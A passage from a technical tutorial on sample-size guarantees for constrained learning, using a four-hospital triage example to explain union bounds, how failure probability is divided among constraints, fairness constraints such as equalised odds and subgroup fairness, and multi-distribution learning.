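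Anything that follows from the m inequalities can be added to the guarantee without increasing the failure probability. Suppose the measured missed-case rates are 9% at hospital 1 and 6% at hospital 2. Each true rate is within 5 points of its measured value, so the true rates differ by at most 13 points. The average of the four true rates is also within 5 points of the average of the four measured rates.

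The PACC definition also requires a near-optimal false-alarm rate, so the union bound must include one more event, E_0, in which the sample of healthy patients is misleading about the false-alarm rate of some classifier. With m + 1 = 5 events, each is allotted a failure probability of 0.01, and the required sample size rises by about another 100 patients, to 86,500 from each of the five populations. If E_0 does not occur, the measured false-alarm rate is accurate, but whether it is close to the best achievable rate also depends on the constraint levels used in training.

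### One dataset for several constraints

The proof does not require the events E_i to be independent, so several constraints can share the same records. Suppose hospital 1 wants to limit both its missed-case rate and the share of its sick patients whose triage decision would change with their recorded sex. If each constraint gets half of δ, the missed-case rate requires about 86,100 records and the sex constraint about 92,600. A single sample of 92,600 is enough for both, whereas separate samples would total about 178,700. An unlucky draw may well make both measurements inaccurate at once, but the union bound still holds when failures coincide.

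Only constraints on the same population can share records in this way. The four missed-case constraints need four separate samples, because records of sick patients at hospital 1 can't be used to estimate the missed-case rate at hospital 2 unless the hospitals assume that their patients are alike.

Guarantees can also share a failure event, which then needs to be counted only once. If a regulator demands a missed-case rate of at most 10% and the hospital's board demands at most 8%, the same E_i covers both constraints. The same happens on a larger scale in constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to earn a high reward while keeping its expected costs below given limits. *Learning with Safety Constraints* (2020) first applies the union bound to the estimated probabilities of moving from one state to another. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S|²|A| of these probabilities,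 or 500 for ten states and five actions. The reward and all the costs depend on these estimates, so a new constraint does not add another 500 events.

### How the sample size grows with the number of constraints

With equal shares, the sample-size formulas change only in that ln(1/δ) becomes ln(m/δ), or ln((m+1)/δ) if the objective is included. The table gives the number of samples per constraint for ε = δ = 0.05, without the objective. The figures for a fixed rule cover only the harmful direction of error, in which the true rate is higher than the measured one.

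| Constraints | Trained linear classifier (VC bound, d = 21) | Rule fixed in advance (Hoeffding) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85,800 | 600 |
| 4 | 86,400 | 880 |
| 100 | 87,900 | 1,520 |
| 1,000,000 | 91,900 | 3,360 |

The probability of a misleading sample falls exponentially with the number of records. Beyond 85,800 records, every additional thousand or so divides the VC bound on that probability by ten. With a million constraints, the failure probability for each must be a million times smaller than for a single constraint. This takes six tenfold reductions, or about 6,100 more records.

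The number of constraints has little effect because the term with d in the numerator of the VC bound is about 210, while four constraints add ln 4, or 1.4, and a million add 13.8. Giving the classifier a 21st measurement raises d to 22 and the requirement to about 89,800, which is about the same increase as going from one constraint to 8,000. Doubling the requirement would take nearly 10⁸⁷ constraints for the trained classifier, but only 20 for the fixed rule, whose bound doesn't depend on d.

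When H is finite and there are m constraints, the union bound covers one event for each pair of a model and a constraint, so m|H| replaces |H| in the formula. Four hospitals that choose from a pool of 10,000 rules therefore need about 2,720 records each, the same number as one hospital that chooses from 40,000. One hospital that chooses from 10,000 needs 2,442.

*Learning with Safety Constraints* explains the logarithm in its own result in the same way. Its proof bounds the objective and each constraint separately, then applies the union bound to all of them.

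However, the logarithmic growth applies to the sample for each constraint, not to the total. If every constraint has its own population, the total grows at least in proportion to the number of constraints, m. Four hospitals need about 346,000 sick patients between them, and a million hospitals would need 92 billion. If a million constraints applied to one population, they would need only 91,900 records between them, provided that each loss had a VC dimension of 21. The failure probability can't be divided equally among infinitely many constraints, and certifying them usually requires uniform convergence over the constraints as well as the models.

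### The count in the published theorems

The PACC theorem of Chamon and Ribeiro gives a sample size proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², which doesn't depend on the number of constraints. Their proof doesn't quite support this, because its total failure probability grows with that number. The proof bounds the error on each of the m average constraints with failure probability δ, and does the same for the share of cases that violate each of the q pointwise constraints. All the constraints then hold at once with probability 1 − (m + q)δ.

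For the four hospitals, with δ = 0.05 and no pointwise constraints, the guaranteed probability is 80% instead of the 95% in the theorem. The proof also uses a bound for the objective, and including it reduces the probability to 75%. With 20 constraints, the guaranteed probability is zero.

The repair is to run the same proof with δ/(m + q + 1) in place of δ. Without pointwise constraints, the sample size becomes

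N_i ≥ C [d + ln((m+1)/δ)] / ε²,

where C is the same constant as before. For any given number of constraints, this is at most 1 + ln(m+1) times the original expression, so the constraints don't turn a finite sample size into an infinite one.

A better proof could not remove m altogether for constrained empirical risk minimisation. Suppose there are m hospitals, and each has a group of patients whom no other hospital sees and who make up 16% of its sick. H contains the rule that flags everybody and one special rule per hospital. Each special rule does not flag its own hospital's group or a large set of healthy patients, which is the same set for every special rule. These rules cannot label any two patients in all four possible ways, so d = 1 however many hospitals there are.

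Each special rule has far fewer false alarms than flagging everybody, so training selects one whenever any of them meets the constraints on the sample. But each misses 16% of the sick at its own hospital, which is over the 15% limit. With 100 sick patients from each hospital, a special rule has about a 6% chance of missing ten or fewer at its own hospital, so with one hospital, training returns an unacceptable rule in about 6% of draws. This rises to 22% with four hospitals and 99.8% with 100. Larger samples reduce the 6%, but for any fixed sample size, enough hospitals make failure almost certain.

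Elsewhere in the same paper, Chamon and Ribeiro do include the number of constraints. Their Proposition 3, which concerns a training method that puts weights on the constraints, has the tolerance

ζ(N) = √{[1 + ln(4(m+q+2)(2N)^d/δ)] / N}

for losses between 0 and 1. The factor m + q + 2 inside the logarithm has the effect of dividing δ into m + q + 2 equal shares, one more than necessary if a single two-sided bound covers the objective. For the four hospitals, this factor adds only about 800 patients per site. The theorem that they derive from the proposition again states a sample size without m.

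In their later definition of constrained learnability, Chamon and colleagues let the sample size depend on the number of constraints, m, and say that it often does. They add that this definition excludes pathological problems with an exponential number of constraints. Their main theorem, which covers both optimality and feasibility, holds with probability 1 − (3m + 2)δ. For four constraints that is 1 − 14δ, so an overall failure probability of 0.05 requires δ = 0.05/14 in each bound. Under the VC bound used here, dividing by 14 instead of 5 raises the required sample size from about 86,500 to 87,000. Chamon and colleagues call the effect of the number of constraints "often negligible" for this reason.

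In *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, Barthakur and Chamon (2025) extend the theory to equality constraints, such as equal approval rates for two groups. With I inequalities and J equalities, their bound on the error in the optimal value holds with probability 1 − (1 + I + J)δ, where the 1 in parentheses counts the objective. Each equality counts only once, even though it limits a quantity from above and below, because they assume two-sided uniform convergence.

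### How much the union bound gives away

The union bound covers the worst case, in which no two failures occur together. If the hospitals knew more about how the failures overlap, they could give each constraint a larger share of the failure probability and collect less data. The table shows how much less data they would need with four constraints, ε = 0.05 and an overall failure probability of 0.05.

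| How the failure events overlap | Joint failure probability if each is 0.0125 | Largest share allowed | Samples, fixed rule | Samples, VC bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0.0500 | 0.0125 | 877 | 86,440 |
| Independent | 0.0491 | 0.0127 | 873 | 86,430 |
| Always together | 0.0125 | 0.0500 | 600 | 85,830 |

The union bound is exact if no two failures can happen together. For example, the measured rate for a single fixed rule can't be both too high and too low.

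If the failures are independent, all m guarantees hold with probability (1 − δ_i)^m. Setting this equal to 1 − δ gives the exact share, δ_i = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m). For δ = 0.05 and m = 4, this is 0.0127 instead of 0.0125, so each hospital needs four fewer patients for a fixed rule. At this δ, the exact share is less than 3% larger than δ/m for any m.

The hospitals can use the exact share if they draw their records independently of each other, though they gain very little by doing so. Each E_i depends only on the records from one hospital, so E_1 to E_4 are then independent, even though the statements about the trained classifier's four missed-case rates are not, because they all concern the same classifier.

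If the failures always happen together, the union bound overstates the probability of at least one failure by a factor of m, and each constraint could have the whole of δ. Knowing how the failures overlap could therefore reduce the sample needed for the trained classifier by at most about 600 patients out of 86,400.

Engineers often regard the union bound as much more wasteful than this. They use it in chance-constrained optimisation, where a decision must satisfy several limits at once with a given probability, under uncertain weather or demand. *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020), on running an electricity grid cheaply within its limits, reports that giving each of k limits 1/k of the allowed failure probability typically makes the solution too cautious, especially when some limits are perfectly correlated. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*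 (2018) finds that the union bound can be very conservative even with the best possible shares. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), a survey, says it can remain conservative even with the best shares and independent constraints.

In those problems, the probability concerns future operating conditions, and the shares determine how far the operator has to stay from each limit. If the load on a power line is normally distributed, cutting its violation probability from 5% to 1.25% increases the necessary safety margin from 1.64 to 2.24 standard deviations, or by 36%. More data would not reduce this margin. In the triage problem, the same cut increases the tolerance at 85,800 records from 5.00 to 5.02 points, and adding a few hundred patients brings it back to 5.00. For a fixed rule with 600 records, the tolerance increases more, from 5.0 to 6.0 points,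 so the engineers' complaint is stronger there.

The power-flow paper avoids the union bound by adjusting a safety parameter until the joint violation probability equals its target. The hospitals can't use this method directly because their failure probability concerns repeated draws of the whole dataset from unknown populations, and they have only one draw.

### Equal and unequal shares

Any shares that add up to at most δ give a valid guarantee, but equal shares are the usual choice. One reason in chance-constrained optimisation is that letting the optimiser choose the shares along with the decision typically makes the problem intractable, as *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) notes. In constrained learning, the developer chooses the shares before training, using an explicit formula for the tolerance, so unequal shares do not make the training problem harder.

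One reason for unequal shares is that some failures would be more serious than others. If hospital 1 is the regional trauma centre, the group might give it a failure probability of 0.005 and the other three hospitals 0.015 each. For a fixed rule with ε = 0.05, hospital 1 then needs 1,060 patients and the others 840 each, for a total of about 3,580, only 2% more than with equal shares.

A smaller share of the failure probability makes a violation beyond the tolerance less likely but leaves the tolerance unchanged. Hospital 1 may still miss 15% of its sick patients even when the guarantee holds. If that is too many, the hospital needs a lower c_1 or a smaller ε_1. Halving ε_1 at the same share would raise its requirement to about 4,240.

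Sometimes nobody knows at the start how many constraints there will be, for example because more hospitals may join. Equal shares for the first four would leave nothing for the fifth. The developer can instead give the i-th constraint the share

δ_i = 6δ / (π² i²).

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these shares add up to at most δ however long the list becomes. With δ = 0.05, the first constraint gets 0.0304, the fourth 0.0019 and the hundredth 0.000003. For a fixed rule, these shares require sample sizes of about 700, 1,250 and 2,540. If the developer had known in advance that there would be exactly 100 constraints, equal shares would have required 1,520 samples for each. The open-ended list therefore requires fewer samples for the early constraints and more for the late ones, so the important ones should come first.

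### Shares that save data

When the tolerances differ, unequal shares can reduce the total amount of data. For a rule fixed in advance, constraint i requires ln(1/δ_i)/(2ε_i²) samples. Increasing δ_i by a small amount t saves about t/(2ε_i²δ_i) samples. If this saving were larger for one constraint than for another, the developer could reduce the total by moving some failure probability to the first from the second. At the minimum the savings are equal, so ε_i²δ_i is the same for every constraint:

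δ_i = δ (1/ε_i²) / (1/ε_1² + … + 1/ε_m²).

Suppose there are two constraints on different populations, with tolerances of 0.01 and 0.05, and δ = 0.05.

| Division of δ | δ_1 (ε = 0.01) | δ_2 (ε = 0.05) | Samples for constraint 1 | Samples for constraint 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.0250 | 0.0250 | 18,440 | 740 | 19,200 |
| Minimum total | 0.0481 | 0.0019 | 15,170 | 1,250 | 16,400 |

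The best split gives the strict constraint 25 times as much failure probability as the other, and saves 14% of the data.

This can conflict with protecting the more serious constraint, because the developer has probably set a strict tolerance where violations matter most. If the strict constraint got only 0.005 and the other 0.045, the total would be about 27,100, or 65% more than the minimum. As a compromise, the developer can weight each failure by its seriousness, w_i, and limit the weighted sum of the δ_i instead of the plain sum. By the same argument, the shares are then proportional to 1/(w_iε_i²), but the developer must still check that the plain sum is at most δ.

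If both constraints concern the same population, the developer can use one sample for both, and should minimise its size rather than a total across separate samples. The smallest N is the one at which exp(−2Nε_1²) + exp(−2Nε_2²) equals δ. Here that is about 14,980, the same number required for the strict constraint alone with the whole of δ, because the failure probability for the looser constraint is only around 10⁻³³ at that sample size.

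For a trained classifier, the choice of shares matters much less. Under the VC bound with d = 21, the two constraints on different populations require about 2.98 million records with equal shares. The split in the second row of the table reduces this number by about 6,000, or 0.2%.

### Shares when the sample sizes are given

Often the data already exist, and the developer can only decide how to distribute the tolerances. Suppose the four hospitals have 2,000, 1,000, 800 and 400 sick patients on record and want to certify a rule fixed in advance. With equal shares of the failure probability, the tolerances are 3.3, 4.7, 5.2 and 7.4 percentage points, so the hospital with the fewest records gets the weakest guarantee.

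To give every hospital the same tolerance ε, set δ_i = exp(−2N_iε²) and solve

exp(−2N_1ε²) + … + exp(−2N_4ε²) = δ.

The left-hand side falls as ε grows, so the equation has one solution, which a computer can find by trial and error. Here, ε is 6.2 points. The hospital with 400 patients receives 0.0473 of the available 0.05 failure probability, and the one with 2,000 receives less than 0.000001.

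This split makes the largest of the four tolerances as small as possible, but compared with equal shares it lowers the smallest hospital's tolerance by only 1.2 points and raises the largest hospital's by 2.9. It makes sense if the group has to publish one figure for all its sites, but equal shares are probably better if each hospital will use its own figure.

With the VC bound, no division of δ can make up for a small sample. For a hospital with records of 40,000 sick patients, the tolerance is 7.07 points with a quarter of δ and 7.05 points with all of it. Reducing the tolerance to 5 points requires more than twice as many records.

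### Why the shares have to be fixed in advance

The developer must choose the shares before seeing the data. Suppose the developer instead waits for the results, then gives almost all of δ to the hospital with the highest measured missed-case rate, to get the smallest tolerance where it is most needed. Any of the four hospitals could have had the highest rate, so the proof must allow each one a failure probability of almost 0.05, and these add up to almost 0.20.

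A developer can validly prepare several splits of δ and choose among them later, provided the guarantee covers all of them, but this has no advantage over fixing a single split. A larger share means a smaller tolerance, so a measurement that is within its tolerance at a larger share is also within its tolerance at any smaller one. The probability that any measurement falls outside its tolerance under any of the splits is therefore at most the sum, over the constraints, of the largest share each might receive. If this sum is at most δ, the developer can give every constraint its largest share from the start, and every tolerance will be no larger than under any of the prepared splits.

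The shares may depend on the sample sizes, as they do when the hospitals equalise their tolerances, as long as the sizes don't depend on what the records contain. A hospital that keeps collecting records until its measured rate looks good breaks this condition. The constraints must also be fixed in advance. Suppose doctors notice while reading the records that the classifier often misses diabetic patients, and they add a constraint for that group. An unused share on the open-ended list doesn't cover the new constraint, because they chose it for its result on this sample. They need either fresh records or a bound that covers every group they might have picked.

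The hospitals can pass or fail one classifier on held-out data without dividing the failure probability, because they would wrongly pass it only if the result were misleading at a site where it violates the limit. They need the division when they want to state upper bounds that hold for every site at once.

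## Constraints on rates within groups and on different populations

The calculations so far assume that each hospital supplies records for a fixed number of sick patients. In practice, a hospital is more likely to export the records of everyone who arrived over some period, so the number of sick patients is random. Many requirements also compare rates between two groups, such as the missed-case rates for men and women, and sampling error then affects both rates.

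### Random group sizes

Suppose hospital 1 exports n records, drawn independently from all its arrivals, and N_1 of them belong to sick patients. Given which records these are, they are independent draws from D_1, so the VC bound holds whatever the value of N_1. The hospital can therefore use the actual count in the formula for the tolerance without increasing the failure probability, provided it fixed n without looking at the results.

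The randomness in a group's count matters when the hospital has to decide how many records to export. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) uses a Chernoff bound, an inequality for counts of independent events. If a group makes up a share p of the population, the chance that a sample of n contains np/2 or fewer of its members is at most exp(−np/8). This is at most δ/2 once np ≥ 8 ln(2/δ), or about 30 expected members for δ = 0.05. The theorem can then use np/2 in place of the unknown count, so the developer can state the guarantee before collecting any data.

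Half the expected count is a very cautious lower bound for a large group. Using it, hospital 1 would have to export enough records to expect 172,800 sick patients to be sure of 86,400. A sharper form of the same bound shows that an expected count of about 87,500 is enough to get at least 86,400 with probability 99.9%. If a tenth of arrivals are sick, the hospital needs to export about 875,000 records.

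### Constraints built from conditional means

Agarwal and colleagues write each requirement as a linear combination of conditional means. A conditional mean μ_j(h) is the average of some quantity between 0 and 1 over the cases that satisfy a condition, such as "sick and treated at hospital 1". The constraints are

Σ_j M_kj μ_j(h) ≤ c_k for each constraint k,

where the developer chooses the coefficients M_kj. For a plain cap on one missed-case rate, a single coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0. To require that hospital 1's rate exceed the rate for all sick patients by at most c_k, the developer sets one coefficient to 1 and another to −1. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, extend this form to models with more than two outputs, which would cover a triage system that sorts patients into "immediate", "urgent" and "routine".

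With N_j cases that satisfy condition j, Agarwal and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

|μ̂_j(h) − μ_j(h)| ≤ 2R + 2/√N_j + √{ln(2/δ)/(2N_j)},

where μ̂_j(h) is the measured mean and R is the Rademacher complexity of H for N_j points, taken at its largest over all possible samples. The error in constraint k is at most the sum of these errors, each multiplied by |M_kj|.

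The theorem's union bound is over the conditional means rather than the constraints, so the theorem holds with probability 1 − (J + 1)δ, where J is the number of means and the added 1 accounts for the objective. Comparing each of the four hospitals' missed-case rates with the overall rate, in both directions, gives eight constraints but only five means. Comparing every pair of 100 hospitals in both directions gives 9,900 constraints but only 100 means.

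The condition must not depend on the model h. This excludes constraints such as predictive parity, which requires flagged patients to be equally likely to be sick in every group. The set of flagged patients changes with h, and some h in the class may flag almost no one, so no sample size ensures enough flagged patients for every h.

A fixed minimum is easier to handle. To require that at least half of flagged patients be sick, the hospitals can assign a loss of 1/2 to each flagged healthy patient, −1/2 to each flagged sick patient and 0 to everyone else, and require the average loss to be at most 0. This is an ordinary expected-value constraint, but an error of ε in the average loss becomes an error of ε/P(flagged) in the share of flagged patients who are sick.

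The method of Agarwal and colleagues returns a randomised classifier, which picks a model from H at random, with fixed probabilities, for each new case. Its risk is the average of the models' risks, weighted by those probabilities. If every model's measured risk is within ε of its true risk, then the randomised classifier's measured risk is also within ε of its true risk, so the certificate covers it with the same ε.

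### Differences between two rates

If each of two rates is known to within ε, their difference is known only to within 2ε. To certify the gap between two hospitals' missed-case rates with a tolerance of 5 points, the VC bound must hold to within 2.5 points for each rate. This requires about 396,000 sick patients from each hospital, compared with 86,000 for a cap on one rate.

For a rule fixed in advance, the hospitals can apply Hoeffding's inequality to the difference itself. Let Δ be the true difference and Δ̂ the measured one. Then

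Pr(Δ − Δ̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp{−2ε² / (1/N_1 + 1/N_2)}.

With ε = δ = 0.05 and equal samples, this requires about 1,200 patients from each hospital. Bounding the two rates separately would require 2,950, because that allows for the largest possible error in both at once, in opposite directions.

The smaller group dominates the sum 1/N_1 + 1/N_2. Even if hospital 2 has practically unlimited records, hospital 1 needs 600. If hospital 1 has only 400, no amount of data from hospital 2 brings the tolerance below 6.1 points.

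### A test for equalised odds

Equalised odds is a common fairness requirement with two such differences. A classifier must flag the same share of sick men as of sick women, and the same share of healthy men as of healthy women. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, explain why nobody can verify this exactly from a sample. Equal measured rates rarely mean the true rates are equal, and small samples may not even allow equal measured rates. With two sick men and three sick women, the possible rates are 0, 1/2 and 1 for the men and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for the women, so they agree only if the classifier flags all of the sick or none.

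Woodworth and colleagues therefore call a classifier α-discriminatory if both gaps are at most α. Their test measures the two gaps on a sample and reports discrimination if the larger one exceeds α/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, it passes a classifier with no gap and catches one with a gap of α or more, provided that

n > 16 ln(32/δ) / (α² P_min).

P_min is the share of the population in the rarest of the four cells (sick men, sick women, healthy men and healthy women). With α = δ = 0.05 and P_min = 0.05, ln(640) is about 6.46 and the theorem requires about 827,000 records. The theorem gives no guarantee for classifiers whose larger gap lies between 0 and α, which may pass or fail.

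This figure is for a single classifier fixed in advance, so most of it comes from loose constants. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each difference, with an allowance for random cell sizes, reduces it to about 155,000. Both figures still depend on P_min, and would be about ten times larger if the rarest cell were 0.5% of the population instead of 5%.

Sampling each cell separately requires fewer records. The 827,000 records contain about 41,000 from the rarest cell. Each rate depends only on draws from its own cell, so the hospitals could instead collect about 41,000 records from each of the four cells, or about 165,000 in total. This requires knowing a patient's cell before collecting the full record, which is easy for sex and harder for a diagnosis.

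The required sample is also smaller if the developer adjusts only one number after training. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, start from a model trained on other data and shift its decision threshold by a correction for group membership multiplied by one adjustable weight. This family of classifiers has a VC dimension of at most 2, whatever the complexity of the original model. Their guarantee adds one error term per group, each based on that group's sample size, and requires the permitted gap to be at least twice their sum.

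If the missed-case rates of two groups may differ by up to 5 points, each rate needs a tolerance of 1.25 points. The VC bound then requires about 202,000 sick patients per group with d = 2, and about 1.8 million with d = 21. Hou and Zhang's own constants would require 228 million, but Hou and Zhang say they did not look for the tightest ones.

### Families of groups too large to list

A classifier can satisfy a constraint for every group on a list and still treat some combination of the groups very badly. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population split evenly and independently by race (black or white) and by gender. A classifier that accepts exactly the black men and the white women accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but rejects all black women and all white men.

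An imperfect classifier cannot be fair to every conceivable subgroup, because it fails for the group of people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore require fairness only for a class G of groups fixed in advance. Each group is a yes-or-no function of protected attributes such as race, sex and age, so G has a VC dimension, as H does.

If G is finite, a union bound over its groups still works well. With 18 yes-or-no attributes, a group can require, forbid or ignore each one, which gives 3¹⁸, or about 387 million groups. Suppose hospital 1 wants to know, to within 5 percentage points, what share of its sick patients belong to a given group and go unflagged. The VC bound requires 85,800 sick patients to cover every linear classifier for one group, and about 94,500 to cover every linear classifier for all 387 million groups at once.

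The list fails when G is infinite, for example if a group is any set of patients for whom a weighted sum of the 18 attributes exceeds a cut-off. We can instead count labellings, as we did for the classifiers. On 2N patients, the classifiers produce at most Π_H(2N) sets of flags and the groups at most Π_G(2N) sets of members, so there are at most Π_H(2N) × Π_G(2N) combinations. The logarithm of this product is the sum of two terms, one for each VC dimension. Here the VC dimensions are 21 for the classifiers and 19 for the groups, and the bound requires about 174,000 sick patients. In the theorems of Kearns and colleagues, the sum of the two VC dimensions also replaces d.

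For thresholds on a single score, covering infinitely many thresholds takes no more records than covering one. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) study models that output a number, and require a prescribed share of each group to score below each of several thresholds, in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*. They point to the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error at all thresholds at once. For a score fixed in advance, 738 records from a group give a tolerance of 5 percentage points at every possible threshold, and Hoeffding's inequality requires the same number for a single threshold. Constraints of this kind don't involve the true outcome, so the records don't have to include diagnoses.

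For small groups, the figure of 174,000 guarantees very little. An error of 5 points in the share of all sick patients who are in a group and go unflagged is the whole of a group that makes up 5% of the sick. Kearns and colleagues accept this limitation in their definition, which requires

(the group's share of the population) × |group rate − overall rate| ≤ γ.

With γ = 0.005, the rate for a group that makes up 10% of the population may differ from the overall rate by up to 5 points. For a group of 1%, the rate may differ by up to 50 points, and for a group of 0.5% there is no limit.

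Woodworth and colleagues reject this kind of weighting because a classifier could then pass while being arbitrarily unfair to a small group. They argue that unweighted rates give developers a reason to collect enough data on minorities. Kearns and colleagues reply, in effect, that some allowance for tiny groups is statistically necessary, since a sample may contain hardly any of their members. Woodworth's unweighted definition seems better for a short list of groups, because the hospitals can collect the missing records. But if an infinite family contains arbitrarily small groups, no finite sample would be large enough for that definition, so the developer needs either the weighting or a minimum group size.

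Large families also create a computational problem. The developer can check four constraints by counting the misses at each hospital, but with infinitely many groups, the developer has to search for the one with the largest violation. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is as hard as a standard learning problem, which has no efficient general solution even for simple groups such as conjunctions of attributes. If the optimiser overlooks the worst group, the measured violation is too low and the certificate may be false, even when the sample is representative.

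Heuristic searches do find violations in practice. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary regressions to audit classifiers on a dataset about communities and crime, with groups defined by weighted sums of 18 attributes. They also trained classifiers that kept the detected violations small while achieving non-trivial accuracy. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common fairness methods often met their constraints on single attributes but substantially violated them on combinations of attributes.

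### Sampling where the model does worst

When the constraints concern different populations, uniform convergence requires a full sample from each, or a total of order m(d + ln(m/δ))/ε². Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, notes that a total of order md/ε² is also necessary for uniform convergence on all of them. Much of this data serves to measure, at every hospital, the risks of classifiers that nobody would ever use. Multi-distribution learning needs less because it gives up that property and seeks only one good classifier. Its goal is

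max_i R_i(ĥ) ≤ (smallest possible max_i R_i(h) for h in H) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The usual algorithm works in rounds and gives each population a weight, starting with equal weights. In each round it does the following:

1. It draws records from the populations in proportion to their weights and trains a classifier with a low average loss on this mixture.
2. It measures that classifier's loss on fresh records from each population.
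3. It raises the weights of the populations with high losses, so that later rounds draw more records from them.

The output is a random choice among the classifiers from all rounds. Step 2 needs few fresh records to measure losses because the classifier is already fixed when they are drawn, so the number needed per population doesn't depend on d. Only step 1 needs a bound that covers all of H, and that bound is for one mixture instead of m populations.

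To see why the output does well on every population, let V be the smallest achievable worst-case risk. The classifier that achieves V has a loss of at most V on every population, and therefore on every mixture, so each round can produce a classifier with a mixture loss close to V. The weight-update rule ensures that each population's average loss over T rounds exceeds the average mixture loss by at most 2√(ln m / T). If the classifiers kept doing badly on one population, its weight would grow until it made up most of the mixture.

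For four hospitals and an error of 0.05, this formula gives about 2,200 rounds. If every round needs new training records, the total is of order (d + m)/ε⁴, and most of the research has tried to reduce it. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao reached (ln|H| + m)/ε² for finite classes in 2022, but their result for VC classes had an extra term. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) posed the remaining gap as an open problem in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*. Peng closed it almost completely, as did Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), working independently, in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*. Peng reduces the number of rounds by keeping the losses on different populations close together, but the algorithm needs exponential computing time. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues reuse records from earlier rounds, and their algorithm needs only a routine that finds the model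 with the lowest training loss.

The table gives the values of these formulas for d = 21 and ε = 0.05. It omits constants and logarithms, so the numbers are useful only for comparing rows.

| Method | Order of the total sample | 4 populations | 100 populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample from each population | dm/ε² | 33,600 | 840,000 |
| Reweighting with new data each round | (d + m)/ε⁴ | 4,000,000 | 19,400,000 |
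| Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao | (d + m)/ε² + dm/ε | 11,700 | 90,400 |
| Awasthi and colleagues | d/ε⁴ + m/ε² | 3,360,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Peng; Zhang, Zhan and colleagues | (d + m)/ε² | 10,000 | 48,400 |

The last row matches the known lower bound up to logarithms (and, for Peng's result, a slightly larger factor). *Learning Distributions from Multiple Data Providers* (2026) still describes the rate for VC classes as nearly optimal. For four hospitals, the apparent saving is a factor of about 3, which the omitted logarithms could easily cancel. The factor approaches d as the number of populations grows, so the method is most attractive for flexible models and many populations.

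The hospitals would also have to supply records on request, because nobody knows at the start which site will be hardest. If they have only fixed archives, each site needs as many records as it would if it were the hardest.

### What the worst-case guarantee covers

Minimising the risk on the worst population is a different goal from meeting the hospitals' constraints. If the hospitals minimised only the largest of the four missed-case rates, flagging everybody would be a perfect solution. To prevent this, they can add the healthy patients, D_0, as a fifth population, where the error rate is the false-alarm rate. The algorithm would then treat a 10% false-alarm rate and a 10% missed-case rate as equally bad.

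The hospitals can recover the original problem by subtracting a target from each loss. They choose a candidate false-alarm rate v, subtract v from the loss on D_0 and subtract 0.10 from the losses on the sick. If some classifier in H has a false-alarm rate of at most v and meets all four constraints, the smallest achievable worst-case value is at most 0. The output then has a false-alarm rate of at most v + ε and misses at most 10% + ε of the sick at every site. The hospitals can approach the best possible rate by trying several values of v. Since they don't know in advance whether a given v is achievable, they also have to measure the output on new records.

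The guarantee applies to the randomised classifier, whose risk is an average over its random choices. Suppose it picks between two classifiers with equal probability. One misses none of the sick patients at hospital 1 and 20% of those at hospital 2, and the other does the reverse. With a new random choice for each patient, each hospital misses 10% of its sick patients on average. If the hospitals instead pick one classifier at random and both use it for every patient, one of them will miss 20%. Randomising for each patient also means that two patients with identical measurements may get different decisions, which doctors or regulators may not accept.

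The reduction in sample size disappears if the algorithm must output a single classifier from H. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every such algorithm needs on the order of dm/ε² samples in total on some problem, as many as drawing a full sample from every population. The algorithm could instead output a deterministic classifier outside H, but Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024) show in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* that converting the randomised classifier into a deterministic one is computationally hard in general, even when ordinary training is easy. They also identify a structural condition under which the conversion can be done efficiently.

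The hospitals could avoid random decisions by letting each site use its own classifier. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, analyse such a procedure for overall error rates. It trains one classifier on an equal mixture of all sites, tests it at each site, assigns it to the sites where it does well, and repeats with the rest. If the average excess error over the sites is at most ε, at most half of them have excess error of 2ε or more, so each round assigns a classifier to at least half of the remaining sites.

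Hanashiro and colleagues assume that the same classifier in H is the best possible one at every site and that label noise is limited. One site alone then needs a sample of order d/ε, much smaller than the usual d/ε². However, checking whether a classifier is within ε of the best takes order 1/ε² records, or d/ε if the site learns its own classifier for comparison. They prove that every method needs at least the smaller of these two amounts at each site. With d = 21 and ε = 0.05, the amounts are 400 and 420, ignoring constants. At ε = 0.01 they are 10,000 and 2,100, so, apart from constants and logarithms, the four hospitals could not use fewer records than if each trained a classifier on its own data.

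## Choosing the constraint levels used in training

So far the hospitals have trained with the same 10% level they want to guarantee. That is enough for near-feasibility, but PACC learning also requires near-optimality, meaning a false-alarm rate at most ε above P*. Training at 10% can fail this requirement no matter how many records the hospitals collect, because random variation in the sample may rule out the best classifier.

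### How the best classifier fails on the sample

Let h* be the best classifier that truly meets the constraints, so that R_0(h*) = P*. Without constraints, the proof that training comes close to the best model is a chain of three inequalities:

R_0(ĥ) ≤ R̂_0(ĥ) + ε ≤ R̂_0(h*) + ε ≤ R_0(h*) + 2ε.

The first and third inequalities follow from uniform convergence. The second holds because training picks the model with the lowest measured risk. With constraints, training picks only among the models that meet the constraints on the sample, so the second inequality can fail if h* doesn't meet them.

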